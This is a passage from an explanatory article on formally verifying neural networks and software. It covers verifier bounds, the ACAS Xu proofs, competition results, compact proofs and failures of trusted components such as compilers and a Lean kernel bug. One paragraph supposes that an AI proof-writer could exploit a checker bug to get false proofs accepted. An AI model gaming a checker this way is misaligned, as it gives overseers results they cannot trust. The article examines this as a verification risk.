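| ReLU(x) | 0 | 2 |
| x − 1 | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 |
| y | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

These ranges are sound, meaning the true values always lie inside them, but an upper limit of 2 doesn't prove the claim. That limit combines ReLU(x) = 2, which requires x to be 2, with ReLU(x − 1) = 0, which requires x to be at most 1. Plain ranges don't record that both terms depend on the same x.

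We can keep that information by writing each quantity as an expression in x, and by splitting the region at x = 1, where the second ReLU switches on:

- For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(x − 1) is 0. So y = x, which is at most 1.
- For x from 1 to 2, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(x − 1) is x − 1. So y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The two cases cover every input, so y is at most 1. Splitting alone would not have proved this, because plain ranges still allow y to reach 2 in the second case.

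Each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, so verifiers avoid splitting where they can. Instead, they bound the ReLU with one straight line below it and another above, and calculate with those lines. When z lies between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(z) is at least λz for any slope λ from 0 to 1. Choosing λ = 1 gives ReLU(x − 1) ≥ x − 1, so y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1, which proves the claim without a split, whereas λ = 0 gives only y ≤ 2. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the bound, much as training adjusts weights. If the best lines it finds are still too loose, it splits a ReLU into its two cases and calculates new bounds for each, a procedure called branch and bound.

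Loose bounds get much worse as a network gets deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced straight-line bounds with plain ranges for some intermediate values in networks that recognise handwritten digits. This shifted the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The landmark case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that it would not fit in certified aircraft hardware. They therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the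 left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out bad advice in situations between those tested. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of the networks for whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds. Until then, specialised tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. With 300 ReLUs, checking every combination of "on" and "off" would mean about 10<sup>90</sup> cases.

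Reluplex avoids most case splits by trying other repairs first. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate unknowns and looks for values that satisfy the network's linear equations, even if some pairs violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs those pairs one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often needed to split only about 10% of the ReLUs.

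They checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Time for completed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
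| Six properties about particular situations | 1 each | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 timed out | 100 hours |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable behaviour that the specification wrongly ruled out. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to recommend a turn when the other aircraft is far away. None of the ten properties requires a network to give the same advice as the table it replaced, so proving all ten would still have left much of its behaviour unchecked.

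### What verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verifiers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. The queries included the property on which Reluplex had timed out. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed only about two seconds for many queries, although it had much better hardware.

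The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five of the competition's sets of queries:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs covered by each query | Average time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within fixed limits | About 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Small changes to one image | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
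| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | Small changes to one image | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Vision Transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to one image | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The Transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGGNet16, but the verifier settled a much lower share of their queries. Attention involves more kinds of curved function than ReLU does, which makes straight-line bounds looser. The choice of queries also matters. Some of those for VGGNet16 change only a single pixel, whereas the Transformer set excludes every image that a simple bounding method could handle. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, but that share depends on which queries were chosen, so it isn't a success rate for networks in general.

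Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 Transformer queries. This may not be a real advance, because the proposers had also removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so these queries would rarely expose a tool that wrongly reported proofs. Ladner and colleagues recorded ten incorrect results from ACT on other sets. They recorded one from α,β-CROWN, on a set designed to contain hard-to-find counterexamples, and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent. The organisers would eventually like to require each tool to output a proof that others can check.

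Memory limits how large a network verifiers can handle, because α,β-CROWN and similar tools normally keep all the weights and bounds on one graphics processor. In one test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a network with a single very wide layer had 4 gigabytes of weights, but calculating bounds for it took 27 gigabytes of memory. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory each needed. When the verifier also had to split cases, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights.

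Better bounds can reduce the number of splits. Bounding each ReLU separately ignores how they vary together, but calculating joint bounds for all of them is slow. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, calculate joint bounds for only a few ReLUs, chosen with the rules that verifiers normally use to decide where to split. On small networks that recognise digits, this let the Marabou verifier settle 49% more queries.

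Verification is still hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a counterexample is easy to confirm, but all known methods for finding one or ruling it out can take exponentially long. A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle, with one input for each true-or-false variable and an output that reaches 1 only if the variables satisfy every condition. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

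### Training a network that is easier to verify

Developers can make verification easier by changing the network. In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) used knowledge distillation to train smaller networks that imitate a larger one. The original had 82,669 neurons and steered a car from camera images. A leading verifier of the time spent an average of 20,000 seconds on each property and then returned "unknown". It took 30 seconds on an imitation with 161 neurons, but that network's steering differed too much from the original's. An imitation with 74,045 neurons took 5,000 seconds and steered much more like the original. The proof covers only the imitation, so developers would have to use the imitation in the car.

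Researchers can also train a network to have tight bounds, which is called certified training. Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained this way. One classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it would still classify 66.0% of the test images correctly after any small change to the image. α,β-CROWN left another 6.6% undecided after 1,000 seconds each. A wider version of the classifier was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but harder to verify. α,β-CROWN proved only 60.3% of the images and left 14.3% undecided.

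### Robustness near known examples is weaker than generalisation

Nobody knows how to specify exactly which images show a dog, so researchers usually verify a partial property called local robustness. They take an example x<sub>0</sub> whose correct class is known, and try to prove that the network assigns the same class to every input x with

‖x − x<sub>0</sub>‖ ≤ ε

The left side measures the distance between the two inputs, often as the largest change to any single number. The Transformer queries in VNN-COMP use ε = 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. All the images in such a region look the same to a person. A new photograph of the same dog, taken a moment later, would normally differ by far more, so the proof doesn't cover it.

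The binary adder shows that a network can be locally robust without generalising. Its inputs are 0s and 1s. If each may vary by up to 0.1, the region around one pair of numbers contains no other pair. A network could be provably robust around every sum in its training data and still get every other sum wrong. Enlarging the region to include another pair would not help, because robustness would then require the same output for both pairs, and their sums may differ.

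Local robustness is still worth proving when an attacker might make tiny changes to an input. The proof shows that no change within a set distance of the chosen examples alters the network's answer, whereas a search could miss one that does.

Some properties cover more varied inputs. One set of VNN-COMP queries concerns small networks that classify sentences, for instance to detect when a user asks if a chatbot is human. For each sentence, the proposers generated rephrasings, converted them all into lists of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained those lists. The network had to classify every point in the box correctly. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. However, a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a proof covers a new rephrasing only if its numbers fall inside the box.

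The safety certificates are closer to whole-domain correctness. Each certificate is a network that marks states of a controlled system as safe. The verifier must show that, within fixed limits, every marked state satisfies the safety rules and the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. VIPER's proof about Pong uses the same kind of invariant. Six of the 12 certificates passed, and the other six had counterexamples. These systems have only two to six state variables, which helps make a complete check possible.

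### Inputs of any length

All these methods assume an input of fixed size. To verify a recurrent network on ten-bit numbers, one can write out its ten steps as a single larger network and calculate bounds for that network. The result doesn't cover eleven-bit numbers, and the network for 1,000 bits would have 100 times as many ReLUs.

No general method can verify every recurrent network on inputs of every length. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) covers the undecidability of the emptiness problem for these networks, which is the problem of deciding whether a network accepts any input. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every network, however long it runs. This is a stronger barrier than NP-completeness, because NP-complete problems can always be solved in principle.

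A proof for a particular network may still be possible if someone can find an invariant. For the adder network, one could draw a region around each of the four clusters of hidden states and use a verifier to check a single step from every point in each region, not just from a sample. If all 16 combinations of region and input bits produce the right output and lead to the right next region, the network adds correctly at every length, provided that it starts in the right region and the bounds allow for rounding errors.

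The regions have to be chosen so that no step takes the hidden state outside them. Suppose one number in the hidden state represents a carry of 1 with any value between 0.9 and 1.1. If a step always brings that number back to between 0.95 and 1.05, the proof works. If a step can increase the error by 5%, the range becomes 0.895 to 1.105, which is wider than the original region, and the proof fails. Errors that grow like this can make a network go wrong on inputs much longer than its training examples.

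### Compact proofs of accuracy

Understanding how a network works can also shorten a proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 small Transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. They wanted to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy over all possible lists.

The most direct proof is to run the network on every list and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 it takes 16,777,216 runs. A shorter proof can use the fact that these networks give most attention weight to the largest number and then copy whatever they attended to. One could therefore group the lists by their largest and second-largest numbers, which gives only 2,080 groups, and calculate how far the smaller numbers in each group could push the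 output towards a wrong answer in the worst case. If the network would still output the largest number, it is correct on every list in that group.

If a proof can't show that the network is right on every list in a group, it has to count the whole group as errors, even though the network may be right on most of those lists. Shorter proofs therefore tend to give looser limits on accuracy. A very short proof might guarantee only 80% accuracy for a network that is 99.9% accurate. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that a more accurate understanding gave tighter limits.

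The main obstacle was noise, the many small irregularities in the weights that have no apparent pattern and are separate from the parts that do the task. Their effects mostly cancel out when the network runs, but a short proof can't cover each combination separately, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which the effects all add up. These worst-case errors accumulate from one part of the network to the next.

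In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks that combine two reorderings of five objects. Their proof ran faster than checking every pair of reorderings and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Proofs based only on earlier researchers' explanations of such networks gave no useful guarantee. Attempting a compact proof is therefore also a strict test of whether an explanation is complete.

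These guarantees are closer to generalisation than local robustness is, because they cover every input in the domain, including those left out of training. But they concern average accuracy, so the network may still fail on every rare input. The domains so far have also been small enough to check directly, while proofs would be most useful for larger ones. For example, there are about 10<sup>36</sup> lists of 20 numbers from 0 to 63, but still only 2,080 combinations of largest and second-largest number. However, 19 smaller numbers can cause more error in the worst case than three can, so the limit may become too loose to be useful.

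### Circuits with a guarantee

Another way to use a network's structure is to prove how closely a circuit, a small part of the network, agrees with the whole. Comparing them on sample inputs can miss disagreements on other inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* combines a copy of the circuit with the full network into one larger network that gives both the same input. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can then try to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance for every input in a given region.

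The algorithm removes a component only if the verifier can prove that what remains still agrees with the original. The researchers compared this with an otherwise identical search that checked agreement only on samples. They ran both on four image networks, with 100 circuits for each:

| Images | Average circuit size, samples | Average circuit size, proof | Sampled circuits that agreed throughout the region | Average time, proof |
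|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The algorithm never removes anything without a proof, so all the circuits found by proof agreed with their networks throughout the region. Most circuits found by sampling disagreed with their networks somewhere in the region, although they were only slightly smaller than those found by proof. The sampling search took less than a second on average.

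A component is normally removed by fixing its output at a constant, such as zero, and the choice of constant can affect the result. A second guarantee therefore requires the circuit to stay within the tolerance for every combination of values that the removed components could produce on inputs from the region. Circuits found with the usual constants met this condition in 33% to 63% of cases.

A circuit may be larger than necessary even if no single component can be removed from it. Suppose three components output a, b and b, and the network combines them with "exclusive or". The two b's cancel, so the result is a. Removing any one component changes the result, but removing both b's does not. The researchers prove that their algorithm avoids this problem if adding components to an acceptable circuit always leaves it acceptable. They also show that combining the two guarantees can ensure this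 condition holds, under certain conditions on the regions and the values inside the network.

A certified circuit can simplify later proofs. If each of its output scores is always within 0.1 of the network's, and its score for the right class exceeds every other score by more than 0.2 throughout the region, the network must also choose the right class there. Verifying the circuit is easier because it has fewer components. However, obtaining the certificate requires many queries that include the full network, so this saves effort only if someone wants to prove several properties of the same region. In these experiments, the regions were again small neighbourhoods of known images.

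## What a finished proof leaves uncovered

A proof is about a mathematical description of a program or network, but people rely on a physical computer that runs compiled code, exchanges data with other software and often acts on the world. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to apply to that running system. Besides the specification, it includes the arithmetic, the compiler, the unverified code around the verified part, the proof checker, the hardware and the assumptions about the system's surroundings. Researchers have documented failures in most of these.

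### Arithmetic

Most network verifiers prove results about real-number arithmetic, but computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in double precision. There, 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>53</sup> comes to 0, because 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 rounds down to 2<sup>53</sup>, while 2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 comes to 1.

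Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find counterexamples to robustness proofs. They trained two small image classifiers and, for each, took 32 test images that the verifier MIPVerify had proved robust. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just complete the proof. Then they found the permitted change that came closest to altering the network's answer, and made tiny random adjustments to it. They repeated this for five ways of running the network in PyTorch, a standard software library. In 82 of the 320 cases, the network changed its answer inside the region that the verifier had reported as safe. On colour photographs, three calculation methods on the same graphics processor produced such failures for 6, 7 and 25 of the 32 images.

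Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove. Ordinary images would fail far less often, but an attacker can choose images the same way. Jia and Rinard also warn against proving robustness for a slightly larger region than necessary and treating the difference as a safety margin, because nobody has established how large the margin must be.

An attacker who supplies the network can do more damage. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misclassify most inputs on a particular type of hardware or software. A sum like the one above can trigger the errors, since its result depends on the hardware or software running the network. Every verifier they tested failed to detect the problem. A verifier that used exact arithmetic would also fail, because the deployed network would still round.

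A verifier's own arithmetic can also differ from the arithmetic in its proof. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses Dafny to verify the part of one verifier that cuts a region of inputs into smaller boxes. The proof uses real numbers because floating-point proofs took the solver too long, but the tool is written in Python and uses floating-point arithmetic. If Python cuts the range from 0 to 1 into ten slices by the published formula, the sixth slice ends at 0.6 and the seventh starts at 0.6000000000000001. This gap is harmless because no double-precision number lies inside it, but the theorem that the slices cover the whole range is not strictly true of the program.

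Whole-number arithmetic avoids rounding errors, which is why Jia and Rinard suggest restricting networks to a coarse grid of values. The extracted adder uses only bits and sums of up to three, so it never rounds.

### Compilers

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a mistake in the translation can make a correct program give wrong answers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) looked for such mistakes by generating random C programs with a tool called Csmith, compiling each one with several compilers and comparing the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid programs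 without a warning. For example, a program compiled with one version of GCC reported that 1 is greater than 255.

CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, did much better. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), CompCert's theorem is that if compilation succeeds and the source program has no undefined behaviour, the resulting assembly code behaves as the source does. Csmith found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. Two others came from a missing limit in CompCert's model of a processor, though a later tool rejected the faulty output. After about six processor-years of testing, Csmith had found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, which optimise the code, though it found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler tested.

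CompCert's users still have to trust several unproved parts. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists them, including the compiler that builds CompCert and the code that expands memory copies into instructions. It also mentions recent bugs in how CompCert printed one instruction and modelled two others.

The condition about undefined behaviour matters even for an adder. A C version of the ten-step loop would read past the end of a nine-bit list. C does not define what happens then, so CompCert's theorem would guarantee nothing about the result.

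*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes one way to avoid trusting a compiler, which is to prove properties of its output. Instead of a trusted compiler, this approach needs an accurate model of the processor and the operating system.

### Unverified code at the edges

A verified component usually exchanges data with networks and files through code that nobody has verified. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs:

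| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interrupted verifier could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Code linking the verified part to networks and disks | 11 | A client could hide an extra command inside a request |

The researchers had searched for more than eight months, including specifically for bugs in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. Most of the bugs they found came from false assumptions. For example, one server relied on the operating system to deliver each client's request in one piece, and crashed when only part of a request arrived. Another relied on a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can duplicate them, so a late duplicate could replace new data with old.

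Fuzzing the compression library lean-zip in 2026 gave similar results. Ten AI agents had written the library and proved it correct in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent, which did not know about the proofs, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, they found no memory errors in the code that Lean generated from the library. The fuzzers mainly tested for crashes and memory errors, so the result is weaker evidence that the output is always right.

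They did find a crash in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. That code took the size of the contents from the file's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file whose header listed a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory.

A similar file exposed a more serious fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, and it calculates that sum with 64-bit wrap-around arithmetic. If n is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the program can write far beyond the space it has reserved. The addition was correct under a wrap-around specification like the adder's, but the runtime needed the exact sum.

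### The proof checker

Lean's kernel is the program that checks every Lean proof. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The kernel accepted it because of a bug. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that when a definition nested one data type inside another in a particular way, the kernel did not check some parts of the definition. A program could hide an invalid expression there and use it to prove "false", from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

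Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* lists all Lean versions before 4.32.2 as affected, along with a test version of 4.33. Someone writing an ordinary proof would not have hit the bug, because Lean's front end rejects the invalid expression. An attacker had to send the definition straight to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that this would also work against comparator, a tool for validating Lean proofs.

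A separately written checker, nanoda, also accepted the disproof, because the version Kumar used was about a week old and had an unrelated bug that the disproof also exploited. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a cybersecurity AI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. Although these mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than a published false proof, they show that a second checker can help if its users keep it up to date.

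The bug matters especially for proofs written by AI. A mathematician is very unlikely to exploit an obscure kernel bug by mistake, but an AI system that tries anything the checker might accept could well find one, much as a program trained only to beat KataGo found a weakness in KataGo's play.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, one of four extra proof checkers that now come with Lean. Con-leche has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. However, the official kernel checked that proof, and a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still affect con-leche. The developers therefore made a version in Rust, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in both compilers.

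Parts of a proof assistant other than the kernel can also mislead people. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used a fault in Lean's text-handling code, not in the kernel's logic, to make a nonsensical proof appear with blue check marks.

Michaud's group used Dafny, which has no comparable small kernel and relies on two large programs, a tool called Boogie and a solver called Z3. For the ten-bit adder, the exhaustive run gives the same result without them. A person can check the eight cases and few lines of algebra for the adder of any length.

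### The surroundings

A proof that a car will not crash needs equations for how the car and everything near it can move. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay in favour of such proofs, accepts that they guarantee this in a given situation only if the physics in the model is right.

Braking is a simple case. A car travelling at speed v that slows at a constant rate a stops within a distance of

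v<sup>2</sup> / (2a)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres, so one can prove that it will stop before an obstacle 30 metres ahead. On a wet road, it might brake at only 4 metres per second squared and need 50 metres. The proof would still be valid for the braking rate it assumes, but the car would hit the obstacle.

Other people are harder to model than brakes. The essay relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. A car that follows them will not cause an accident if its sensors are right and other road users obey the law. The essay's author later added more conditions, including that no pedestrian jumps out where the car can't avoid them and that no lightning or meteor strikes the car. It is hard to know when such a list is complete.

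The condition about sensors also limits the overall guarantee. Nobody can prove that a camera will detect every pedestrian, so engineers estimate its failure rate from tests. The guarantee for the whole car is then a probability, and it can be no stronger than the evidence about the sensors.

### Testing the assumptions and checking inputs

After a proof, it makes sense to test mainly what the proof assumes. Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit that skips the verified code and tests its connections to everything else, for instance by dropping and duplicating network messages. It detects 13 of their 16 bugs, but they designed it with those bugs in mind, so it may do less well on new ones. Davis and colleagues generate inputs that satisfy the preconditions in their Dafny model, run the Python program on them and check the postconditions. A failure shows that the program differs from the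 model.

Some assumptions can be checked every time the program runs. A monitor is code that does this while the system is in use. For the published adder, it could look like this:

```python
def checked_add(s, t):
    if len(s) != 10 or len(t) != 10:
        raise ValueError("Each number must have ten bits")
    if any(bit not in (0, 1) for bit in s + t):
        raise ValueError("Each bit must be 0 or 1")
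    return add(s, t)
```

Without the second check, adding zero to a list that starts with a 2 and continues with zeros gives an answer worth 4. The proof does not cover that input, and the program returns no error.

A monitor cannot detect every broken assumption. Suppose the calling program lists the highest bit first, while the adder expects the lowest bit first. The inputs pass both checks, but 3 + 7 comes out as 5. Testing the complete system on a known sum would reveal the mistake.

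Monitors can also check outputs. This is especially useful for tasks such as factorising large numbers, where answers are easy to check. Users can then rely on the answers that pass, even if nobody has verified the program that found them. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* proposes a similar check for driving, in which simple, verified code blocks any action by a neural network that would break the safety rules. But if this code uses the same faulty distance reading as the network, it may let a dangerous action through.

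A system can easily check whether an input lies in a declared domain, such as a range of speeds and distances. Checking whether an image resembles the training data is much harder, because a training distribution has no sharp boundary. The system also needs a safe response when a check fails. Stopping with an error message works for the adder but not for an aircraft in flight.

The monitor also becomes part of the trusted base. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that verifies the C monitors that the Copilot system generates. The tool relies on Clang, which is unverified, and users must make sure that the compiler they choose does not change what the monitor does. The tool's developers plan to revisit using CompCert, which would remove the need to trust an unverified compiler.

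### Combining the evidence in a safety argument

A safety argument breaks a large claim, such as "this system is safe enough for this use", into smaller ones. For each, it gives the evidence and the assumptions that remain. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe part of such an argument for software that can shut down a nuclear reactor:

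1. Engineers draw a diagram that connects ready-made blocks from a library of more than 100 types.
2. A code generator turns the diagram into C.
3. A separate program compares the C with the diagram, block by block and connection by connection, and checks that each block runs after those it depends on. It shares no source code with the generator, so the same hidden fault is less likely to affect both.
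4. If this check succeeds, CompCert compiles the C.

These steps are evidence that the compiled program does what the diagram specifies, but engineers also have to validate the finished system because the diagram itself might not shut the reactor down at the right moment. Berard and Kreckel later improved how CompCert copies memory. Unproved code had expanded these copies into instructions, and replacing it with proved code made the trusted base smaller and the program faster.

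Tests are still useful after a proof because a proof about source code covers only one layer of the system, while a test exercises the program, compiler, runtime and processor together.

Doubts about a proof's assumptions add up. If a proof depends on five assumptions and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 1 in 200. Testing the assumptions can reduce that chance, which a more rigorous proof would leave unchanged.

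The proved theorem may also differ from the claim it is meant to support. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

Keles argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead list what they have proved, what they have not, and what they trust. For the addition program, such a list could look like this:

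| Claim | Evidence | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The published program adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly, with wrap-around | A run of all 1,048,576 pairs | The test is right, and the computer in use behaves like the one that ran it |
| The Dafny translation does the same | A Dafny proof | Dafny, Boogie, Z3 and the conversion functions are right |
| The edited program is correct at every length | The invariant and the eight-case table | Python carries out each step as the proof describes, and memory does not run out |
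| Only valid inputs reach the published program | The checks in `checked_add` | Every call goes through them, with the lowest bit first |
| Wrap-around sums suit the purpose | Worked examples that users have reviewed | Future uses need the same behaviour |

None of these claims is about the original network.

### What aviation standards accept

Civil aviation has detailed rules on when a proof can count as evidence. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers are expected to trace code back to written requirements. Its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, allows proofs to replace some tests. Developers must justify the claim that their method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. They must also state and justify every assumption, including those about the target computer. Some tests on that computer are still required, because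 analysis alone can't establish that the finished program works properly with the hardware.

Neural networks fit these rules poorly, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Aviation companies still want to use the networks, for example to see in poor visibility or predict the best flight path (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025, *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews whether existing standards are compatible with machine learning and sets out what a new standard would need.

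In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asked developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that their data represents those conditions. Developers must also give numerical bounds on how well the model generalises and check them against test data. Such bounds usually concern average error rather than error on rare inputs.

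ED-324, an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, is still a draft. SAE and EUROCAE (2025), the American and European bodies writing it together, planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists a target date of 31 December 2026.

The existing rules for ordinary software might cover a distilled algorithm. Developers could write requirements for the extracted program, trace its code to them, prove it correct under DO-333 and leave the network out of the aircraft. This would work only for tasks whose requirements they can state precisely, which rules out recognising a runway in a camera image.

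## How far proof has scaled and whether it can reach powerful AI systems

The proof that the edited adder works at every length takes eight cases and a few lines of algebra. Useful programs are far larger, and a proof about one of them used to take experts years. In 2026, AI systems began to write such proofs in weeks. The speedup makes it practical to prove certain facts about software that millions of people use, and it bears on an older dispute about whether anyone could prove a powerful AI system safe.

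### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that the language model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project. All the libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

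Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short function that receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library. A fuzzer calls the entry point with millions of different strings and reports any that cause a crash. To turn such a test into a theorem, the researchers kept the entry point and replaced "every string tried so far" with "every string up to a certain size":

for every input d smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally when run on d

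EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors (such as writing past the end of a list) and failed assertions. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible share of them. In a few weeks, Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points in Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

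The theorems are about machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set. A mathematical model of the processor lists the contents of its registers and memory and has a rule for how each instruction changes them. A proof has to follow the program through these rules, and it needs something like an invariant for each loop, as the adder's proof did. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, and about 180 million lines in total. Keles puts the total at a billion, but the length of a proof is a poor guide to how much it establishes.

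The strength of these theorems depends on the assertions in the original test. If an entry point called the ten-bit adder and ignored the answer, the proof attempt would reveal that the adder crashes on lists shorter than ten, but an adder that always returned ten zeros would pass. If the entry point instead called `check`, which fails an assertion whenever a sum is wrong, the same theorem would establish that every sum is right. Good tests for a distilled algorithm therefore already contain most of a specification.

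### Bugs found along the way

Trying to prove a false theorem is a good way to find out why it is false. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

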